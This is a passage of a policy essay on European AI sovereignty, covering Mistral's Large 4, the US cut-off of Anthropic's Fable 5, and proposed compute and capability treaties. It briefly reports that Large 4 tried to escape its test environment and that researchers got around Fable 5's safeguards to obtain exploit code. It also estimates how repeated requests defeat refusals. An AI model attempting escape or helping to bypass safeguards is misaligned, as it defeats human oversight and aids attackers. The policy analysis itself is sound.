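Three weeks is a short time to test a model of this size, particularly since Mistral was still training it. The partners have not published their findings or said whether they could have delayed the release. Cybernews reports that Stock also said Large 4 had tried to get out of its test environment, and that Mistral had expected this and prevented it. Anyone who downloads the model has to contain it themselves.

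Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models, according to news.at. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 20 different requests would have a 50% chance (1 − 0.966^20) of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an answer may not be useful. Even so, refusals at this rate would not delay a persistent person for long.

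When Mistral runs a model on its own servers, it can notice someone repeatedly trying to get around the model's refusals, close the account and fix the weakness for all users at once. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machine, and it cannot withdraw the model if a serious flaw turns up later. The model's refusals also come only from its training, so further training can weaken them. The licence permits retraining, and a criminal would retrain the model even if it didn't.

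Mistral used to leave safeguards largely to its users. Mistral AI's *Model weights* says older models were "not tuned for safety" so that users could set up moderation to suit their own purposes. The company has since become more careful, and it keeps one version of Large 4 closed. That version is better at advanced security work, and Mistral gives it only to vetted partners that agree by contract to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to examine. Mistral evidently thinks some capabilities are too risky to publish, so it accepts in its own business the principle behind a ban on releasing certain weights.

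Mistral has a reasonable defence of what it did publish. Guillaume Lample says that attackers already get around the safeguards of closed models. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, Mistral adds that these safeguards can stop defenders from proving that a flaw is real. Large 4 also added little to what attackers could already download, since Xiaomi's open MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored higher on the combined cybersecurity index. But every developer slightly behind the leader can truthfully make this last argument about its next release, and the strongest freely available model will still keep getting stronger. A single company that holds back changes almost nothing, so a release rule only makes sense if it also binds the Chinese developers.

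### Would Chinese models do?

A European company can get a stronger open model today than Mistral's. Mozilla's assessment lists three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8, among the leading open models and puts Mistral's Medium 3.5 well below them. Mozilla published it before Mistral's Large 4 came out, but the preview of Large 4 still scored below Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index.

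Mozilla thinks open models in general are ready for most work. In the year to spring 2026, the best open score rose from 22 to 54, close behind the best closed model. By late 2025, open models also handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it is likely to interpret these figures favorably. But its survey also found that, although 79% of developers use open models, only 51% of those users get them into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models.

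Mozilla blames this difference on a lack of tools and trust, and sees fixing that as an opportunity for Europe. European companies could sell security, compliance and the software that connects models to a business without building another frontier model. If this is right, Europe could stop training large models and still earn a lot from AI.

Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, moved from OpenAI to Mistral in May 2026 and announced in October that it was leaving Mistral for the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Its founder, Christian Kroll, told Politico that Mistral's models were a year behind the competition and that the Chinese ones cost half as much and performed better. According to Xataka's *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral*, he also complained that Mistral's servers were often overloaded, that France's nuclear power did not fit Ecosia's climate goals, and that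 Mistral was not fully sovereign because it had foreign investors.

Kroll was judging Mistral's older models. The interview appeared on the day Mistral opened the preview of Large 4, and Lample invited Ecosia to try it. Large 4 came out about half a year behind the American leaders rather than a year, which partly addresses the complaint about quality. The complaint about price still applies, since Xiaomi's stronger model costs far less per task.

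Ecosia rejected Mistral over its foreign investors and planned to switch to Chinese models through Melious, a German company that runs more than 60 open models with European providers. Once the weights are on a European server, a Chinese developer has no say in how Ecosia uses them and no access to its users' data. Kroll later told EU-Startups that he had chosen open models and not China as such. According to IT之家's *不满 Mistral 表现，德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型*, he also concludes that Europe can now use ever better open models without spending billions to train its own.

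In a column in Le Monde, Mensch called it "a fundamental error" to think that open models made by others would be enough, ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports. He told Politico in Berlin that the United States and China might both put export controls on AI, according to DC News. His best argument, which he made in September, is that customers want to know they will have better models in a year, and that Mistral can promise this only "by continuing to train our models ourselves", as Mint quotes him.

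He is right that having a model's weights on a European server doesn't guarantee better weights next year. Several Chinese companies compete to publish the best open model, so it would hardly matter if one of them stopped. But they all answer to the same government, which could stop them all at once. Mistral promises better models than its current ones, but it needs American chips and new investors to deliver them, and it could keep that promise while staying behind the Chinese companies. Mistral itself resells a Z.ai model, so it evidently agrees with Kroll about what some customers need today.

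A European developer is therefore best understood as insurance in case China stops publishing its models. It uses capital that Europe could invest elsewhere, and its customers get a somewhat weaker and more expensive model. How much Europe would lose under a treaty depends on whether the treaty also binds China. If Europe stopped training and China did not, European companies could keep downloading Chinese models and might notice little difference for years, but they would have no European developer training new models if China later stopped publishing.

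If China stopped as well, Europe would have no new Chinese models to lose access to, so the insurance would be worth much less. Europe would keep every model it had already downloaded, the best of which would be Chinese. It would still have no copies of the stronger American models, which Washington could continue to ration.

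## Building frontier models or relying on foreign ones

In June 2026 the US government barred every foreigner from Anthropic's two strongest models for 18 days. European governments have argued ever since about whether Europe needs its own frontier models or only dependable access to foreign ones.

The argument depends on the difference between access and possession. Access means using someone else's model with permission that the owner can withdraw. A European bank that sends its questions to Claude has access. Possession means having a model's weights on machines you control, as a company does once it has downloaded Large 4 or China's Kimi K3. Nobody can take such a model away, though a successor isn't guaranteed. The strongest American models are closed, so Europeans can have access to them but can't possess them.

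### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

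The Commerce Department issued the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was an export control, which governments normally apply to goods such as weapons and chips. American law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

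The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

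Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but inventing these results would have been risky because anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. If the results are right, Washington cut Europeans off from a model because of something a Chinese model could already do.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The cut-off lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return for the lifting of controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). It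 also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. European customers therefore got back a slightly more restrictive product, on terms that Anthropic had settled with the US government.

The practical damage was probably modest. Fable 5 was three days old when it became unavailable, so few companies can have moved important work to it, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The precedent matters more, and it isn't limited to Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

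Americans lost the models too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign. A company that checked nationality when customers signed up could obey the next such order by cutting off only foreigners. Fewer American businesses would then complain, and Washington might take longer than 18 days to reverse the order.

### Europe negotiates with the White House

The European Commission's first response was mild. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, quoted in News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Politicians outside the Commission were blunter. In *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje,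 2026), the liberal group in the European Parliament condemned the decision and asked for faster investment in research and computing capacity. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists calls for AI sovereignty from both Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and the far-right politicians Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders.

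The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. The Commission had published a package on technological sovereignty nine days before the order, according to DigiconAsia. The package covers chips, cloud services, open-source software and the use of AI in energy. None of these measures would have kept Fable 5 running in Europe, because a law on European cloud services can't oblige an American company to disobey its own government.

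Brussels then opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off rather than the company that made it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that had lost access. It isn't clear that the talks achieved anything, since Anthropic was already working with Washington on a new filter and would have wanted its American customers back anyway.

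European experts called the order a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Without building its own models, Europe could try to secure its access through contracts or trade policy. Contracts would not have helped in June, because they protect a customer only against the supplier, and Anthropic wanted to serve its European customers and said so. Trade policy could do more, because it gives Washington a reason to hesitate, but a government that invokes national security may well accept losing some trade.

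Having a copy of a model would have helped, but the best one available wasn't European. Mistral's strongest model in June was Medium 3.5, which scores 5 on the current Intelligence Index. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, which is much stronger, came out on 16 June, in the middle of the cut-off. The episode is therefore good evidence that access to American models is insecure, but weaker evidence that Europe has to train its own.

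### What the Commission's experts recommended

On 15 July the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, published the views of more than 100 experts on what Europe should do. The office had brought them together in April, two months before the order, so much of the report was probably not a reaction to it. According to the Commission's summary, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), the experts called non-frontier models "an imperfect substitute" for frontier ones and warned that the next one to two years could be decisive.

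The experts recommended that Europe build its own frontier models and secure access to foreign ones at the same time. To build them, Europe would first have to make itself attractive to private investors, who pay for nearly all frontier development. The experts named computing power and the energy to run it as the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted easier access to capital for growing companies, clearer law on the use of copyrighted and personal data in training, and better ways to attract and keep researchers. Some suggested that governments also back a few risky projects, including approaches to AI that differ from today's.

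The experts wanted the EU to identify its leverage and develop a strategy for using it to secure access. They listed the EU's market size, regulatory strength, industrial base and lead in some technologies that AI depends on. ASML's chip-printing machines are the obvious example of such a technology. The experts also saw an opportunity in cooperating with trusted partners that face the same problem.

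The report doesn't represent the Commission's official position, and the forum behind it included European AI developers and investors, who would benefit from a building programme. That is a reason to be wary of its warning that the next year or two will decide everything. Such a warning is convenient for anyone seeking money now, and Arthur Mensch told French deputies roughly the same thing in May.

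"Imperfect substitute" is a fair description, but how much the imperfection matters depends on the use. A weaker model is less of a problem for a factory planning its maintenance than for a bank that has to find the flaws in its software before attackers do, because the attackers may have a better model.

### The September turn

By September, European leaders seemed to have settled on using foreign models. On 4 September Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens and the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, briefed all 27 commissioners. The Armenian site mitk.am cited two officials as saying he advised the commissioners to worry less about winning the race to build AI and more about using it to raise productivity. In her annual speech to the European Parliament in mid-September, Ursula von der Leyen said Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology to get the most out of it.

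Some European companies agreed. Max Junestrand runs Legora, a Swedish company worth €6 billion that sells AI tools to law firms. He said trying to build a competitive frontier lab now looked like wishful thinking, and that he would rather Europe thought harder about how to use the technology.

The Brussels think tank Bruegel had made the most careful version of this case in February. Its paper *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) starts from the claim that a lead in AI does not last, because computing gets more efficient and developers can't stop others from learning from their models. A country that spends heavily to reach the frontier therefore gains only a temporary advantage. The larger benefit would come from using AI to raise productivity, which Bruegel thinks the United States has not yet managed either. European companies could adapt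 models to their own specialised data and build them into factories that already compete worldwide.

Bruegel also argues that the rules a developer has to follow matter more than its nationality. A European company can build a biased model or sign an objectionable contract just as an American one can, so the EU should enforce its laws equally on everyone and not favour European suppliers.

Cost strengthens the case. By the figures Mensch gave French deputies, a gigawatt of computing power costs about $10 billion a year. Mistral's research budget is €1 billion, so a single competitor with a gigawatt would need several times as much for its chips alone. ITPro reports an estimate of €115 billion over ten years for sovereign AI in the EU, more than six times the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA Europe commissioned the research behind the €115 billion estimate, and the trade body's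 members are mostly American companies that would rather Europe kept buying from them. Still, the estimate works out to €11.5 billion a year, which is close to Mensch's figure for one gigawatt, so it isn't absurd as the price of one serious competitor.

Following the frontier is much less expensive than catching up with it. Mistral's cluster for Large 4 drew about 10 MW, which at Mensch's rate costs $100 million a year, so the 81 days of training would have cost a little over $20 million in computing power. Small clusters probably cost more per megawatt than a gigawatt site, and the figure excludes staff and earlier experiments. Even so, most of Europe's spending on a near-frontier model goes to the research organisation behind it, which costs about €1 billion a year. Governments can afford that even if they don't believe Europe will ever lead.

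Supporters of using foreign models also say that Europe is good at adopting AI, but official statistics show lower adoption than political speeches suggest. Von der Leyen said in November that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counted 20% at the end of that year, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The two figures presumably measure different things. Eurostat's breakdown by company size is more useful, with 55% of large companies using AI and 17% of small ones.

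Low adoption may support Bruegel's view better than high adoption would, because it leaves more to gain. Companies that had considered AI and decided against it most often cited a lack of expertise, which a stronger European model would not fix.

Bruegel's case has two weaknesses. Followers catch up with any given model, as Large 4 did within about half a year, but the leaders keep improving, and the gap could grow if AI speeds up their research. The more serious weakness is that Bruegel wrote four months before the June order. European law can regulate how a foreign company behaves in Europe, but it can't make the company stay when its own government forbids it. Bruegel also recommended open-source models and enough European computing power to get through a disruption, and that advice looks better since June.

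### Mensch's case against dependence

Mensch replied to the September turn in a Le Monde column quoted by ITPro. He rejected the argument, which he had heard from "serious people", that Europe could build on AI invented elsewhere as it had with most internet services. Nobody owned the internet's protocols, he answered, whereas companies own closed AI models. What an application can do depends on the model inside it, so the model's owner has power over every business built on top and can raise prices, retire a version that customers rely on or cut them off without notice. He cited June as proof. Access had returned, he wrote, but Europeans had no part in the decision.

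Mensch predicted that if Europe gave up, it would get only "second tier export versions" of models developed elsewhere and pay trillions of euros for licences. Some evidence supports the first prediction. Anthropic already sold the same model in two versions, and when the restrictions eased, American organisations got the less restricted one back first. The reason was security, but that would matter little to a European customer with a weaker product. Mensch gave no calculation for the trillions, and competition between American and Chinese suppliers should keep prices well below monopoly levels.

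At a digital summit in Berlin in early November, he said that concentrating on industrial AI while leaving frontier models to the United States and China was an "absolute trap", according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. He argued that industrial applications need a model that can reason, so whoever controls the model also controls the factory software built around it. He thought Europe had enough talent and lacked only capital and computing power, which he called a balance-sheet problem.

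This is awkward for a company that itself sells mainly to industry. Mensch says manufacturing is Mistral's largest market and names Airbus and ASML as partners. His position is consistent, though, because he wants Europe to have both the applications and the models. He was less convincing when he denied that customers would have to accept a higher price or a weaker model for the sake of sovereignty, since Ecosia had just left Mistral for cheaper Chinese models.

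His argument works best against closed models, since nobody can cut off or reprice an open one that a company has already downloaded.

Some people who want Europe to build frontier models don't sell them. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025) propose that a group of "bridge powers" develop frontier models together, and argue that this is feasible and essential to their sovereignty and security. They work at Oxford University, the European Council on Foreign Relations and elsewhere. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is from CeSIA, the French safety group that thought the Paris Call too weak. Evidently a person can want both stricter limits on advanced AI and a Europe able to build it, since a country with its own laboratory probably has more influence over the rules.

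A partnership would also let several states share the cost of a gigawatt data centre that would be too expensive for any one of them, but they would have to agree on where to build it, who may use the model and who decides when to stop. They would still have to buy their chips from Nvidia, so the US government could obstruct the partnership as easily as it could obstruct Mistral.

Junestrand's views suggest how a European business can accept part of both cases. He considers building wishful thinking, but he answered "yes" when asked whether lacking the American models that can find and exploit security flaws was a competitive disadvantage. For a company like his, the lesson of June is that Europe needs better guarantees of access.

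### Three laboratories by 2030

By contrast, the German government presented a plan to make the country sovereign in AI by 2030, on the same day as Mensch's interview in Berlin. Industrial AI is one of the plan's main priorities, but Germany also intends to help create at least three European frontier laboratories by that year. Mensch welcomed the ambition but warned that no single country could achieve it alone.

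Three laboratories with Mistral's research budget would together cost about €3 billion a year and would probably stay behind the frontier. Three with a gigawatt of computing capacity each would together spend about $30 billion a year on computing. If Europe had the money for only one competitor of that size, dividing it among three would leave each too small. But with several laboratories, one failure or foreign takeover would not end the effort.

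Takeovers are a real possibility. According to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*, the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known developer of language models, in April 2026. Canada is friendly, but Germany no longer controls the company it had expected to compete with Mistral.

On 13 November the heads of the 27 EU governments met in Dublin for their first full discussion of AI. Mensch asked them for speed, money and close coordination, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). They also heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned since 2023 of profound risks from the technology he helped invent. Macron wanted European customers to give European technology companies their first big contracts.

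Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), citing Le Monde, explains that the leaders had not met to take immediate decisions. They decided very little, but agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed to invest at least €500 billion in technological sovereignty, most of which has yet to be secured, and promised a proposal on how to finance it. The figure covers chips and computing power as well as models, so it is not the price of one European frontier model.

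António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, pointed to the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034, as the main source of public money. Member states are already arguing over how much of it should go to competitiveness. Even if they agree, most of the money would arrive after the one to two years that the AI Office's experts considered decisive.

The leaders also discussed international safeguards for advanced AI. According to the Greek site InfoCom, Costa thought the EU's experience with the AI Act would let it help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The leaders thus discussed how to build stronger models and how to control them on the same day. If they are offered a treaty, they will have to weigh those goals against each other.

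Von der Leyen sounded more worried on 30 November than she had in September. At a press conference with Snabe, she said Europe "may be behind in building the frontier models" and needed to speed up, according to Yeni Şafak. She said that if Europe relied on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others", who would decide what Europeans got. She called access to the most advanced models a question of geopolitical power.

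This was a change of emphasis more than a reversal. She was there to present Snabe's plan for industry, whose ten initiatives are mostly about computing capacity, chips and applications such as preventive health care. Virkkunen had already denied in October that Europe had given up on frontier AI, saying that it was risky to depend completely on other countries. In September the Commission stressed that Europe could benefit without leading, and in November it stressed the danger of having nothing of its own. The two statements are compatible, and together they amount to a policy of following the leaders while keeping a backup.

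### What Europe has besides Mistral

The largest public project is EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, a company founded in Milan in 2016. On 19 June, a week after the American order, the Commission chose it as the only winner of a competition to build a frontier model. EUROPA plans an open-source mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. The prize is one year's use of up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers.

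AI Central describes 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing power as more than any European company has assembled on its own, which is very unlikely to be true. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Blackwell chips. For 2.5% of EuroHPC to match that, its 12 supercomputers would together need computing power equal to about 150,000 of these chips (3,800 / 0.025), 50% more than the Commission plans for one of its future gigafactories.

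However, EUROPA has more time than Mistral did. Mistral used its chips for about 81 days, equivalent to running 840 chips for a year. The prize would cover that if EuroHPC had the computing power of roughly 34,000 Blackwell chips. EUROPA may therefore have enough computing time for a training run about as large as Large 4's, provided it receives the full 2.5% and wastes little of it. But Mistral had an experienced team and several earlier models to learn from. A developer that must serve 24 languages equally also has to spend effort on some that few customers will pay for.

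The Commission chose a single winner, whereas Germany wanted three laboratories. Choosing one concentrates scarce computing power but, as AI Central notes, leaves no fallback if EUROPA fails.

A second project, the European Future AI Lab, has more money but is further from producing anything. European countries have agreed to set it up as a joint venture with private companies to work on frontier models. It has initial funding of more than €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. There is reason to doubt that date, because France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, and in July the AI Office was still promising updates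 on it. Germany also has a frontier AI programme at SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation.

None of these projects has yet produced a model to match Large 4, and Mistral's team is the only one in the EU that has repeatedly trained and sold large models. If a treaty stopped new training runs in 2027, Europe would lose one working developer and the models these projects plan to build.

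### What governments have been willing to pay for

European leaders say they want both secure access to foreign models and models of their own. When they lost access in June, they went to Washington within two weeks to get it back. Work on building European models has moved much more slowly. The Dublin meeting, held five months after the order, set a date for the next discussion.

The first €1 billion or so for the European Future AI Lab roughly equals one year of Mistral's research spending. At Mensch's price, that money would buy about 100 MW of computing power for a year and leave nothing for researchers. EUROPA's share of public supercomputers might be enough to train one model of Large 4's size. The EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund helped to lead Mistral's last funding round, but private investors have provided most of the company's funding. The planned gigafactories are a much larger commitment,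 at about €30 billion, but Mistral would have to share them, and much of the money is supposed to come from private investors.

These amounts are sensible if Europe wants to keep a few teams capable of training large models in case foreign suppliers fail, but far too small if it expects to overtake OpenAI. Governments may spend more from 2028, and the German plan suggests that at least one wants to. So far, though, they have treated a European model as insurance and access to the best foreign models as something their economies need now.

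## What four kinds of treaty would forbid Mistral to do

Mistral has already signed an international text on AI safety, the Paris Call, which does not forbid the company anything. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed it on 9 November. The others include the large American developers and Domyn, which leads the EUROPA project. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands also signed.

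The developers promised to publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, to let qualified outsiders test the models and to have a way of shutting them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Mistral can keep the shutdown promise only for models on its own servers, because it cannot recall weights it has released. Governments and developers also agreed to develop a common way to test for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions. The news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* adds that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU makes the AI rules for three of the six signing states.

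Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, António Guterres asked UN members for a global framework for managing AI risk within a year. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Neither the Paris Call nor the UN appeal sets a common limit on a model's size or capability.

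Any estimate of how a real limit would affect Mistral has to draw on draft treaties, company proposals and older arms control. There are four basic designs. A compute cap limits the operations used to train a model, and a capability ceiling limits what the model can do. A national freeze holds each state at its present level or share. A two-class treaty allows some states or developers to do what it forbids to others.

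Each kind of treaty has different effects on Large 4 and on a successor trained with ten times as much compute. Large 4 most likely took 1 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the successor would need 1 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Mistral's new site near Paris could train the successor in about three to six months if no customers used the chips.

### A cap on training compute

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty around a compute cap. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

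Large 4 is 10 to 20 times over the main limit, but it would stay legal because the draft bans new training runs and Mistral finished this one in October. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the models with public weights, so they try to prevent large modifications to them instead.

Mistral could not train such a model again. At 40% utilisation, the cluster that trained Large 4 performs 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Mistral trained Large 4 for three weeks between the preview and the release, but the cluster would use up the 10^23 FLOP allowed for further training of an existing model in about seven hours. The major update Mistral announced for the end of the year would almost certainly break the rule. Customers could still adapt Large 4 to their own documents without needing approval,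 because that takes far less than 10^22 FLOP.

Mistral could still train smaller models, but under close supervision. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, which its cluster reaches in 44 minutes, it would have to submit its training code and give inspectors access to its data. It could use only methods from an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, physically present, would both have to approve the run in writing.

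The limit on chips would affect some of Mistral's customers. Eight Blackwell GPUs have the computing power of about 20 H100s, so a bank that runs Large 4 on eight of them in its own building would have to declare the machine, and perhaps move it to a monitored data centre and use it remotely. The bank would keep the model but lose some of the privacy it wanted from having its own copy.

Scher and colleagues would also forbid most research on better training methods, because they think the compute needed for any given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a laboratory that obeyed the cap could build a model as good as Large 4 in two to three years. Inspectors would check compliance with the research ban partly by interviewing researchers. The ban might hurt Mistral more than the cap, since the company tells investors that its methods get more out of fewer chips.

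Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which specify thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and Aguirre both put the limit at 10^27.

| Ban above | Proposed by | Large 4 | Successor with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 10 to 20 times over | 100 to 200 times over |
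| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | at the limit or up to twice over | 10 to 20 times over |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti; Aguirre | 50 to 100 times under | 5 to 10 times under |

The answer for the middle row depends on whether the treaty's threshold covers only pre-training or later stages of training as well. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree on which it should cover. Large 4's pre-training probably took 6 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, under 10^25, and reinforcement learning probably took the total over 10^25. Mistral relies heavily on reinforcement learning, so it would want negotiators to count only pre-training.

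A limit of 10^27 FLOP would not constrain Mistral for years, because the Paris site would have to run without interruption for more than two years to reach it. But Miotti would also ban speeds above 10^19 operations per second. If that limit applied to a whole cluster's peak speed, the cluster that trained Large 4 would be just under it at 9.5 × 10^18, while the Paris site would be over it at 3.5 × 10^19. Mistral could still train Large 4's successor, but only on the old cluster, which would take 10 to 20 months. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would allow both.

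The EU's AI Act also contains a FLOP threshold, but crossing it is legal. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can argue that it doesn't. The developer has to notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's lighter rules for open models don't apply above the threshold. Large 4 is probably just over the threshold and the successor would be far over it, so Mistral would have these duties for both models but could still train, sell and publish them.

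The same compute threshold can therefore trigger very different rules. Miotti and Aguirre also set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, above which a developer would have to be licensed or monitored.

Any cap also uses compute as a proxy for capability, though the two can match poorly. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Mistral's hypothetical successor to Large 4 would take more, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP would forbid it while letting Anthropic go on training most of its current range, which is already much stronger than Large 4.

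By Kaplan's figure, a typical Claude model of 2026 took at most five to ten times as much compute to train as Large 4, while Grok-3 took more than 20 times as much. Anthropic's lead over Mistral in compute for the final training run is smaller than its lead in chips would suggest, so more of its overall lead must come from better methods and from the experiments that precede the run.

### A ceiling on capability

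On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a capability ceiling in a post by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the post proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise them as safeguards and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

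For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). OpenAI proposed this as an industry standard and, as InfoCom points out, did not say who would enforce it or what governments would do. States could write the same rule into a treaty.

A ceiling needs a scale. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One takes the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all N tokens:

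log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln p.

A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Laboratories usually treat such scores as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out. The text that the models had to predict was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Assuming natural logarithms, the scores convert into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token:

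| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | reason usefully in steps |
| a more recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | solve open problems in mathematics |
| a future model | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

The improvements look small, but Pachocki argues that each brought abilities nobody had predicted. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and stop there until they can monitor models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a limit nor a date.

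Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they settled on compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Perplexity has one advantage over most tests of capability for a treaty, because developers can watch it fall during pre-training and stop before it crosses a line, rather than finding out afterwards.

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity misses reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

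| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a considerably stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also finds little change in the perplexity of OpenAI's models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A treaty that measured only perplexity would have detected hardly any progress in that time.

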